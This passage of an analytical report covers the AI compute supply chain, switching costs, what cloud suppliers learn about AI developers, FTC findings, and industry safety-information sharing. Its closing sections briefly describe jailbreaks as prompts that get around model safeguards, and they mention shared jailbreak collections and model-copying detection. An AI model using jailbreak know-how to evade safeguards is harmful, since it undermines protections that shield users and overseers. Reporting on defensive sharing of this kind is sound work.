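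Some of Nvidia's competitors told The Wall Street Journal that customers were "fearful of being punished" for also buying from other chip makers, according to Windows Central. The competitors have an interest in saying so, and they were describing other companies' fears, not a delivery that Nvidia had delayed.

The largest developers do not appear to have suffered for buying chips from companies other than Nvidia. OpenAI ordered chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, in October 2025. Four months later, Nvidia promised to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, and it then guaranteed OpenAI's payments for the Ohio data centre. Anthropic made its own deal with AMD in July 2026, and Nvidia bought more Anthropic shares in November. These cases do not show whether smaller customers can switch as safely, because a small cloud company would be easier to punish.

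Nvidia also denies favouring the companies it part-owns. After announcing a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, it promised to make every customer a top priority "with or without any equity stake" (3DTested). Nvidia's own staff don't seem to get all the chips they want either. Fortune (2026) found that GPUs were scarce even for the research teams of Bryan Catanzaro, whose field includes the kind of work behind Nemotron.

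### Price and quality of service

It is hard to tell whether suppliers charge their competitors more than other customers, because the contract totals that developers and cloud providers publish combine price and quantity. Two developers that each promise to spend $100 billion may be getting very different amounts of computing.

It is even harder to prove that a supplier is giving poor service on purpose. Altman complained that Microsoft could not meet OpenAI's needs, but Microsoft was short of capacity for everyone, and late deliveries from other companies were still limiting its capacity in the autumn of 2026. If a cloud provider deliberately withheld a rival's chips, the rival might also see a missed date and a plausible explanation.

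The market for models provides a clearer case of unequal service. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, the programming tool Windsurf did not get direct access on the first day. Its competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot apparently did, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion at the time.

### The Windsurf and Claude cut-offs

In June 2025 Anthropic cut Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf. He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell its models to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to use what it had for "lasting partnerships".

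The shortage may have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf in particular. Cursor and GitHub Copilot also competed with Anthropic's own programming tool, Claude Code, and they kept their access. Windsurf lost access because OpenAI was expected to buy it, though the purchase later fell through.

Windsurf's users could still use Claude Sonnet 4 if they opened their own accounts with Anthropic and entered the access key in Windsurf. This limited the revenue Anthropic lost from its decision and let it deal with the users directly. Windsurf had to offer its customers a less convenient product or persuade them to use another model.

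Two months later Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access to Claude through the API. Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms bar customers from using Claude to "build a competing product", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, which quotes Wired. OpenAI replied that it used the access to improve safety and for benchmarking, which it called standard in the industry.

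Both explanations could be true, because an engineer who compares GPT-5 with Claude learns where GPT-5 needs work. OpenAI lost a useful point of comparison and a tool its programmers liked, but it could still train its models and serve its customers.

There is no well-documented case of a cloud provider or chip maker refusing compute to an AI developer because the developer was a rival. The nearest example is from October 2025, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had to pay for its own research and models, and that each time it turned down some business, "the day after, I feel better" (CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). He was explaining why Microsoft did not take every order, and he did not name a customer it had refused.

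Contracts help explain the difference. Businesses that buy Claude can mostly leave when they like (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and Anthropic was able to drop Windsurf just as quickly. Compute contracts, however, often run for years and bind both sides. A cloud provider that broke one would lose sales and face a lawsuit, and other developers would hesitate to sign with it.

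### Renting from a rival's owner

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, one of its large compute suppliers, is much easier to end. Anthropic rents capacity in SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres, and SpaceX's AI division develops the competing Grok models. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the contract first became public through SpaceX's filing, and Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month. inter.capital puts the total at up to $45 billion, or three years of payments at that rate, and reports that either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

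SpaceX could therefore take a large amount of computing away from a competitor within three months without breaking the contract, but it would give up $15 billion a year. Under the condition for a profitable refusal, that makes sense only if many of Anthropic's customers would move to Grok, or if SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else or needed them for its own models. The last two are more likely in a shortage.

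The clause also protects Anthropic, which can leave if it finds cheaper computing or if demand falls. By October 2026 Anthropic's commitments to SpaceX had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. The notice period may have changed too, and Anthropic would have good reason to want a longer one as it relies more on Colossus.

### What it takes to move

A developer that dislikes its supplier's terms can move its work to another cloud or another type of chip. Moving to a cloud with the same chips is fairly easy, but changing to a different type of chip takes several steps, starting with the software.

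Most AI researchers write their programs in a general framework such as PyTorch. The framework calls kernels, small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a particular chip. Nvidia's kernels use its CUDA software, and AMD's equivalent is ROCm. A fast kernel closely fits the chip's memory and layout, so engineers have to rewrite the important ones for a new chip design. They must also adapt the code that divides a model among thousands of chips and moves data between them.

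They then have to test the model again, because the new chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Such differences occasionally change a word in a finished model's output. During training they can build up over weeks, so engineers need to check that the model is still learning as well as it did on the old chips.

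Moving the data is usually the smallest problem. The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second can transfer them in about eight minutes. A training collection of 10 petabytes would take nine days to transfer and, at an assumed fee of 5 cents per gigabyte, cost $500,000.

There are no public measurements of how long it takes or how much it costs to move a whole frontier model. As a rough guide, 200 engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $100 million over six months. A large developer can afford that, but it may struggle to find 200 people with the right skills.

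Unused commitments can cost far more. Suppose a developer still owes a cloud provider $10 billion and finds another that would do the same work for $6 billion. If it moves, it pays $16 billion in total. Until it has used up the commitment, moving adds to its bill whatever the new provider charges. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft, for example, average nearly $7 billion a year until 2033.

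A growing developer can avoid much of this problem by leaving its existing work where it is and giving new work to another supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic have diversified mostly in this way. But if growth stops, a developer is still bound by its commitments to suppliers. Kahn warns that Anthropic's commitments could then put heavy pressure on its margins, since its customers have made no matching promises.

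Rewriting software for a different supplier's chips is probably getting easier. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already using AMD's MI355X chips when it arranged to receive two gigawatts of the newer MI450. It had therefore already done part of the work. *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal also includes using Claude to speed up development of ROCm, AMD's GPU software. If AI can write good kernels, Nvidia loses some of the protection it gets from customers' investment in CUDA.

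### OpenAI's other suppliers

OpenAI had one cloud provider in 2023 and now has contracts with AWS and Google as well as Azure. It has also taken two large steps to depend less on Nvidia's chips.

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD chips. In return AMD gave it a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as it puts the chips to use and AMD's share price reaches set targets. For every $100 in AMD's share price, the full warrant is worth about $16 billion, or $2.7 billion per gigawatt. The warrant works like a discount paid in shares, and is some of the best public evidence that a large developer can get better terms by buying from a supplier's competitor.

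Much of the AMD plan has yet to be carried out. In November 2026 OpenAI reserved 457 megawatts of capacity for six years from TensorWave, a small cloud company that uses AMD's chips (Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). That is about 8% of the plan's six gigawatts, if it counts towards that total. TensorWave had 35 megawatts installed at the time and has to grow about thirteenfold by early 2028 to deliver what OpenAI reserved.

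OpenAI also designed a chip of its own with Broadcom. In October 2025, the two companies announced a plan for ten gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029, according to HWLibre's *OpenAI and Broadcom partner on custom AI chips*. OpenAI (2026) presented the first chip, Jalapeño, the following June, when samples were already running one of the company's smaller programming models in the laboratory. The chip is for inference only, so OpenAI still needs other chips to train its models.

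OpenAI said the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, but that figure leaves out some earlier work. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date the start of design to mid-2024, about two years before the launch. They tested the chip at OpenAI's invitation and rated it better than Nvidia's Blackwell, which is not Nvidia's newest design. The chip also has to work reliably in large numbers outside the laboratory.

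These orders show how long a developer waits for an alternative even after it has chosen one.

| Order | Announced | First capacity due | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own chip, with Broadcom | October 2025 | End of 2026 | 10 gigawatts |
| Anthropic's AMD chips | July 2026 | First half of 2027 | 2 gigawatts |
| OpenAI's AMD chips at TensorWave | November 2026 | 2027 | 0.457 gigawatts |

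A developer that lost a supplier tomorrow could not wait that long. Other clouds have little spare capacity in a shortage, so the share of the developer's sales that no other supplier could support would be higher than its list of suppliers suggests. Capacity it has already reserved elsewhere protects it much better than being free to look for more.

### Where the dependence lies now

OpenAI's legal dependence on Microsoft has fallen a great deal since 2023, but its spending has changed more slowly. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes OpenAI accounts in which about 81% of the cost of revenue (mainly the cost of serving customers) went to Microsoft. By contrast, Microsoft got nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 from customers other than frontier model companies. A sudden break would therefore hurt OpenAI more, though Microsoft would also lose a large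 part of its future orders.

Microsoft will probably buy 40% of the Jalapeño chips that OpenAI designed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*. Microsoft is also one of the companies whose data centres will house them. OpenAI may therefore end up renting its own chip from Microsoft, the cloud provider it wanted to depend on less.

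Chip makers have gained some of the power that individual cloud providers have lost. A developer that rents Nvidia's chips from four providers can use competing offers to bargain with each of them, but it still relies on Nvidia. AMD's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium reduce that reliance, and Anthropic uses all of them. Broadcom has become important to both OpenAI and Anthropic, since it works on OpenAI's chip and supplies the TPUs that Anthropic uses.

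The alternatives to Nvidia also share many of its suppliers. TSMC makes Jalapeño (TechInsights, *OpenAI Jalapeño*) as well as the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. All of these chips need advanced memory and packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Huang has boasted that Nvidia secured plenty of memory, wafers and TSMC's packaging, saying "I've got all the memories, I've got all the wafers" (3DTested). He called the general scarcity "fantastic for us". Nvidia's early orders could leave less for competing chips, whether or not Nvidia intends this.

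*OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung. Samsung makes memory and runs its own chip factories, so the partnership could give OpenAI an alternative to TSMC if it extends to manufacturing. OpenAI and Anthropic depend less on any one cloud provider than they did in 2023, but until such an alternative produces chips in large numbers, they will depend about as much as before on a few companies further down the supply chain.

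## What a supplier learns about its customer

A developer that rents 100,000 chips has to tell the cloud provider a good deal about its plans. It must forecast how much computing it will need, describe the chips that would suit its models, and let the provider's engineers help when something breaks. A provider that also owns shares in the developer, or has a licence to its technology, learns more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train their own models, so this information could help them compete with the developer.

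| What the supplier learns | How it finds out | How this could help a competing product |
|---|---|---|
| Models, code and research methods | IP licence, engineers working at the partner | Saves failed experiments |
| Outputs of the developer's models | Licence, running the service | Can serve as training data |
| Chip and data-centre needs | Joint design, capacity forecasts | Lets the supplier build for the next generation of models early |
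| Usage | Operating the computers and the model marketplace | Reveals which kinds of model customers want |
| Sales and finances | Revenue share, reports to shareholders | Reveals which products are worth copying |

### The FTC's documents

Most of the public evidence comes from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the agency's technology staff. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over contracts and senior managers' documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The firms supplied material until September 2024.

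The documents are unusually frank because managers wrote them for colleagues. But the staff removed names and many figures to protect trade secrets, and often wrote only that "at least one" provider did something. Readers usually can't tell whether a quotation comes from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, or whether all three did the same.

### Models and research methods

The staff found that more than one partnership gave the cloud provider access to the developer's core technology, including details of the newest models and the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. One provider called its partnerships a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. According to another document, working with a developer would let the provider "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models". Executives at one provider, however, agreed that because they had invested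 in a developer, they should not duplicate that spending on their own models.

A company that has a model's weights can run and adapt the model, but to build a successor it also needs to know how the developer made the model, including which mixtures of data worked, which training runs failed and why. Much of this knowledge is in engineers' heads. At least one partnership let employees spend most of their time on teams at the other company, and one firm described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

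At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. This is the clearest plan in the documents to use a partner's technology to develop a possible competitor, although the staff do not report whether the provider carried it out.

Microsoft's later statements give some idea of how a licence helps. In November 2025 Satya Nadella told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Microsoft had built an agent into Excel using its rights to "all the IP from the GPT family". Its engineers taught the model to work with formulas and correct its own mistakes. By July 2026 Microsoft was using its in-house model MAI-Code-1-Flash in Excel, also with further training. The engineers could probably reuse practice tasks and tests from the first project without copying any of OpenAI's code.

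Mustafa Suleyman's October 2026 comparison of MAI-Base-2 with the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol is more direct evidence. Microsoft reportedly used private technical information about OpenAI's models to make the comparison. If a team knows how well a rival's model predicts text and how much computing it took to train, it has a target and can tell whether its own methods are wasteful.

Access to OpenAI's secrets did not by itself give Microsoft a leading model. At the time of Nadella's interview, Microsoft's latest text model ranked 36th on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Nadella said he didn't want to use computing power to duplicate GPT. Microsoft had trained only a small model, and its contract had restricted its work on AGI until the month before the interview, so the low ranking is weak evidence that OpenAI's secrets were of little use.

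### Chips and data centres

One cloud provider told its managers that its partnership was a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". It expected the partnership to improve its chips, networks, software and data centres. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so a provider gains a lot from knowing what its largest customers will want before they place an order.

A provider can also learn about a developer's model from its technical requirements. If a developer asks for servers that can each hold 1.5 terabytes of weights, stored at 4 bits per parameter, the provider can work out that the developer is planning a model of up to about 3 trillion parameters. Requests for faster connections between chips, or more memory for long conversations, would reveal other parts of the design.

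Joint chip design depends on this kind of detail. One participant in a partnership estimated that the developer's feedback had improved the chips' performance for the price. At least one provider also wanted to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

OpenAI's chip project with Broadcom is the best-documented case. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's chip programme, Nadella replied, "All of it," and confirmed that the only exception was OpenAI's consumer hardware. He said Microsoft would first build OpenAI's systems for OpenAI and then "extend" them. *Microsoft will use OpenAI custom chip effort to inform its own* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Microsoft planned to apply the lessons to its own chips. Nadella also said that Microsoft had earlier given OpenAI some of Microsoft's own technology, from the supercomputers the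 two companies built together.

Microsoft is designing its Maia chips to suit its MAI models. If OpenAI discovers that a certain balance of memory and processing speed works best, Microsoft can use that result without paying for the failed prototypes. Maia 200 was already producing test results when Nadella spoke, so OpenAI's work is more likely to influence a later version. Broadcom may also own parts of the design that OpenAI has no right to pass on.

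In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they were still working together on "next-generation silicon".

### Usage and sales

A cloud operator learns something about a customer from how its machines are used, even if it never reads the customer's data. Microsoft used about 16,000 chips for 38 days to pre-train MAI-Base-2. If another company had hosted that run, it would have seen the chips start together, work for five weeks and stop, and could have guessed that a new model was coming.

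The operator could also estimate the scale of the project. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Pre-training needs roughly six calculations per token for each parameter the model uses to process it. The operator could therefore divide the total by six to estimate the product of active parameters and training tokens, but couldn't determine either number from the total alone.

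The operator of a model marketplace can see what customers buy. According to the FTC staff, at least one cloud provider tracked how often customers used the provider's own models and those of other companies, and used the figures in business decisions. If most requests to a partner's expensive model are for short, simple tasks, the provider may train a small model for them. This affects every developer that sells through the marketplace, including those with no partnership with the provider. Microsoft listed nearly 1,700 models on Azure in 2024.

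A supplier that receives a share of its customer's revenue can calculate the customer's sales from the payments. At OpenAI's 20% rate, a payment of $2 billion to Microsoft would mean that OpenAI had $10 billion of sales covered by the agreement. Microsoft will lose this source of information once OpenAI's payments reach the cap, though as a large shareholder it will probably still receive OpenAI's financial accounts.

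Some providers got much more detail. One saw weekly revenue trends and news about the developer's customers, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. Providers could also see figures for the developer's own API, which would not appear in their own bills. One of the five firms called developers' financial information "very sensitive".

Board seats were another way for suppliers to learn about their customers. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, but a spokesperson confirmed that Microsoft would continue to receive information. Before that, the investor Reid Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

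### Three concerns and two dissents

The FTC's staff ended with three areas to watch:

- The partnerships could make computing and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get. One provider complained internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers". In 2023 one wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods.
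- Contracts and technical differences could make it harder for a developer to change provider. OpenAI agreed to move its work to Azure in July 2019, and its public code suggests that the move was still going on 17 months later.
- Cloud providers could use a partner's technical and business information to develop competing products.

FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the findings but dissented from the section that raised these concerns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even the partnerships themselves. He pointed out that the staff had excluded any analysis of the effects on competition from the scope of their work. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read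 it with "tremendous skepticism".

Ferguson thought the partnerships could do harm. He considered AI perhaps the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the largest technology firms, and he wanted the FTC to stop those firms from protecting their dominance by controlling AI developers. He also warned that early regulation could stifle the technology or drive it abroad. He became the FTC's chairman three days after expressing these views.

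Holyoak (2025) shared these objections in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, though she valued the detail about how the partnerships worked. She suggested that future studies examine a different question, whether contracts between cloud providers and developers might impose design requirements that restrict free speech.

The commissioners' criticism is fair but limited. The staff repeatedly write that a provider "could" or "may" use information against its partner, and they did not measure any lost sales or higher prices. But the objections do not weaken the evidence of what the providers received. The documents also include a plan to train on a partner's outputs and the actual use of marketplace data in business decisions, though neither proves that a partner lost business.

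### What has changed since 2024

The staff's documents come from a period when nearly all of OpenAI's computing ran on Azure. OpenAI now also buys from Amazon, Google and others, so Microsoft sees less of its work and each new supplier sees some of it. Amazon supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a forecast from one could help Amazon judge what the other will need. Broadcom is in a similar position because it works on OpenAI's chip and on the Google chips that Anthropic rents.

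Under the October 2025 contract, OpenAI still had to share many of its research techniques and breakthroughs with Microsoft, as Fortune reported, but only until 2030 at the latest. Since April 2026, OpenAI has also been able to license its models and products to other companies, which could give another supplier similar knowledge of them.

One of the April changes may have reduced what OpenAI learns about Microsoft. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models, and those payments showed how well the models were selling on Azure. OpenAI may still receive sales reports under another term, but neither company has announced such a term.

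Anthropic's stock market listing has made public its revenue, compute commitments and percentage of sales through cloud marketplaces. But a supplier that receives weekly figures still learns of a sudden change long before other investors do.

### What OpenAI held back about o1

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, which led to an argument about what Microsoft was entitled to know. On a video call that autumn, Suleyman asked OpenAI's staff to explain how o1 worked. The Information's *Microsoft's AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI* reports that he was annoyed because OpenAI had not given Microsoft documents on how it made the model think before answering. The account comes from a person on the call and two Microsoft employees who heard about it from colleagues.

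In June 2024, Albergotti (2024) reported in *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* that Suleyman had already looked at the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4, and that this made some people at OpenAI uncomfortable. According to Albergotti's sources, Microsoft had rights to products that OpenAI had launched but not to its most secret research. But Microsoft often saw products long before launch, because the companies worked together to prepare them for large numbers of users.

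OpenAI's o1 was both a product and the result of new research. Microsoft could reasonably claim the model itself once OpenAI had launched it, but whether that claim included an explanation of the training method depends on contract terms that the companies have not published. The October 2025 contract treats confidential methods as a separate category, which at least makes this kind of disagreement easier to define. It is unclear whether the argument over o1 led to that wording. By April 2025, access to OpenAI's models was also causing tension between Nadella and Sam Altman, according to TechSpot's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

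OpenAI may have gained only a few months by staying silent. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a reasoning model and described how it had trained it. Albergotti thought OpenAI was not very worried about Microsoft's access, because AI was advancing so fast that anything Microsoft saw would soon be out of date.

### The failed purchase of Windsurf

OpenAI's $3 billion agreement to buy the programming tool Windsurf collapsed in July 2025. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* attributes the collapse partly to Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, which would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest rival in programming tools and owns GitHub Copilot, one of Windsurf's main competitors.

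The evidence for this explanation is second-hand. Garfinkle (2025) reports in *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* that OpenAI confirmed only that its exclusive right to negotiate had expired. Anthropic had also cut Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June, which made Windsurf's product less attractive. OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to give up its rights to Windsurf's technology, but Microsoft had good reason to ask for something in return.

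Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, a co-founder and a small group of staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). If Microsoft's rights did prevent OpenAI from buying Windsurf, they hurt both partners. OpenAI didn't get the engineers, Microsoft didn't get the technology, and a competitor of both got to use it.

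### Safeguards and where they fail

A confidentiality clause limits who may see a partner's information and what they may use it for. It works best when misuse leaves a trace, such as a copied file. An engineer who has spent a year with a partner's training code can't forget which experiments failed, and it would be hard to prove in court that a later design came from that knowledge. Staff may also ignore the rules. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* reports that Microsoft's engineers downloaded important OpenAI software without following the procedures the two companies had agreed.

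An information barrier might let the cloud team see the developer's forecasts and technical problems, while software blocks the in-house model team from opening those files and records any attempt. The barrier is weakest at the top of the company, where someone has to divide chips between customers and in-house researchers and needs to know what both want. It also doesn't protect information that the competing team may lawfully see. For example, Suleyman ran Microsoft's consumer AI products when he studied OpenAI's algorithms, and Microsoft's licence gave it rights to OpenAI's software.

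Outsiders know very little about the barriers the cloud providers use, and the FTC's study left that question open. The FTC also asked how providers might steer customers towards their own models. A partner's sales figures could make that steering more effective.

Encryption during processing, often called confidential computing, relies on the hardware instead of the provider's staff. Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and while sending it, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and an administrator of the machine could then read it. With confidential computing, this happens in several steps:

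1. The processor sets aside a protected area that the cloud provider's own software cannot read.
2. The processor sends the customer a signed statement identifying the hardware and the program it is running.
3. The customer checks the statement and then sends the key to its encrypted weights.
4. The processor decrypts the weights only inside the protected area.

Hardware-based encryption can stop a cloud provider's employee from copying a model. It does not hide the number of chips, the hours they run or the electricity they use, so the provider could still detect a large training run. The customer also has to trust the chip's designer, which for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium is the cloud provider itself. Researchers have repeatedly defeated this kind of protection when they had physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider always has. For GPT models that Microsoft runs under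 its licence, encryption against Microsoft would be pointless.

The remaining option is to tell the supplier less, as OpenAI did with o1. A developer can hold back research until it launches a product, or split its orders among several cloud providers so that none sees all of them. But the supplier's engineers will take longer to make a model run efficiently if they don't know how it works, and a provider with a poor forecast may build the wrong data centre. A supplier that feels shut out may also invest more in its own models.

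### Why a customer may share too little

Economists have shown that a customer can lose by sharing accurate information with its supplier, even if the supplier never repeats it. *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition* (Lode Li, 2002) models one manufacturer that supplies several competing retailers. When one retailer shares private information with the manufacturer, the others can often work it out from what the manufacturer does next, which Li calls the leakage effect.

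Suppose two developers rent computing from one cloud provider and compete for the same users. The number of units that users buy is equally likely to be 120 minus the price or 80 minus the price, and only the first developer knows which. Each unit needs one unit of computing, which costs the provider nothing to supply.

If the first developer keeps its forecast private, the provider charges 50 whether demand is high or low. The developer orders about 27 units when demand is high and 7 when it is low, while its uninformed rival always orders 17. If the first developer shares its forecast with the provider, the provider charges 60 when demand is high and 40 when it is low. The rival infers demand from the price and adjusts its order, so both developers order 20 units when demand is high and 13 when it is low.

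| Average profit | Forecast stays secret | Developer shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 1,667 | 1,733 |
| First developer | 378 | 289 |
| Rival developer | 278 | 289 |

The first developer loses 89 by sharing, partly because the provider charges more when demand is high and partly because the rival can now respond. The provider gains only 67. But if an accurate forecast also saved the provider 50 by preventing it from building too much or too little, its total gain would be 117. The developer won't share without a payment, but any payment between 89 and 117 would then leave both of them better off.

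Such a payment is hard to arrange because the provider cannot judge a forecast's value before seeing it, and a developer short of chips has a reason to exaggerate. Compute commitments help, because a developer that must pay for what it forecasts will be more careful. Li also finds that leakage can help a customer when the secret is about costs. A retailer with low costs would like its rivals to know, since they may then order less.

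A customer that keeps its plans quiet may still reveal them through its orders. In *Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain* (2009), Krishnan Anand and Manu Goyal study an established firm and a newcomer that buy from the same supplier. The established firm knows more about demand, and the supplier can gain by telling the newcomer how much the established firm ordered. The established firm may therefore disguise what it knows by ordering a quantity that suits its customers less well. A developer that delayed a large order to hide a new product would face the same trade-off between secrecy and meeting demand.

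When a supplier also competes with an AI developer, the developer's decision to share its forecast depends on how far it trusts the supplier's information barrier. Suppose sharing the forecast saves each firm $50 million, but the developer loses $70 million in sales if the supplier's in-house model team sees it. Without a barrier, sharing would leave the developer $20 million worse off. It will share if it believes the barrier has at least a 29% chance of holding.

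If sharing a training method brings the same saving but a leak would cost the developer $500 million, the barrier needs at least a 90% chance of holding for sharing to be worthwhile. This would explain why the firms the FTC studied shared forecasts and chip requirements fairly freely, while OpenAI resisted explaining o1.

The calculation covers only the two firms. If the secret is a dangerous flaw in a model, people outside both firms benefit when the developer reports it, but neither firm has a commercial reason to count that benefit.

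## Safety information shared between competing developers and suppliers

A dangerous flaw that a developer finds in its own model often exists in competitors' models too. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, tend to work on several companies' models because developers train them in similar ways. A developer can share the flaw and its fix without making either less useful to itself, unlike a sales forecast, which might lose value once competitors have it.

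Warnings still have drawbacks for the firm that gives them. If a firm shares evidence that its model can break into computer networks, rivals also learn how capable the model is, perhaps months before its release. Another firm may need the prompts, the test software or details of the training to reproduce the problem. Customers may remember only that the model failed, and if the warning leaks, attackers can use it.

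### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviews AI models, in 2021, well before any law required such reviews. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or before either company builds it into a product. Reviewers also try to find out what the model can do, since a large model may have abilities that nobody planned. The board has reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

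Microsoft acted without the board's clearance at least once, in 2022, when it tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The article summarises a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. If their account is right, the board could review a release but could not in practice stop one, because Microsoft already had the model and ran it on its own computers.

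It is unclear whether the board still exists. The companies did not mention it when they announced their contract changes in 2025 and 2026. The original reason for it remains, since Microsoft can deploy OpenAI's models until 2032. But a two-member board now covers less of the market. OpenAI can sell through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft develops MAI models that OpenAI has no obvious right to inspect.

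### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a nonprofit industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. SpaceX's AI division is not a member, nor are any startups or smaller developers.

All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, as announced in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

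- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting the training data
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or acting without human control

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all related to safety or security. If Anthropic reported a jailbreak, Microsoft could test its MAI models against it, improve its filters, or generate training examples that teach a model to refuse, but it could not use the report to plan a competing product. This limit is harder to apply to reports about dangerous abilities. An engineer who reads that a rival's model has become much better at finding software flaws also learns that such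 progress is possible, and may guess how it was achieved.

Members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for "dual-use" prompts, which either a researcher or an attacker might ask. The forum reports that this led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it has not published how many warnings they exchanged or who sent them, so a member could receive a great deal and contribute almost nothing without outsiders noticing. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment in an online discussion, points out that the full agreement is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell how the forum would enforce it. It also argues that a private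 channel could still help, because a company's lawyers may approve sharing research with rivals even when they would not approve publishing it.

The forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers that are not members. Nvidia, which is also not a member, formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with Microsoft, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others to build and share open security tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

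### Joint work against model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to detect adversarial distillation, meaning training on their models' outputs in breach of their terms of service. The report, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

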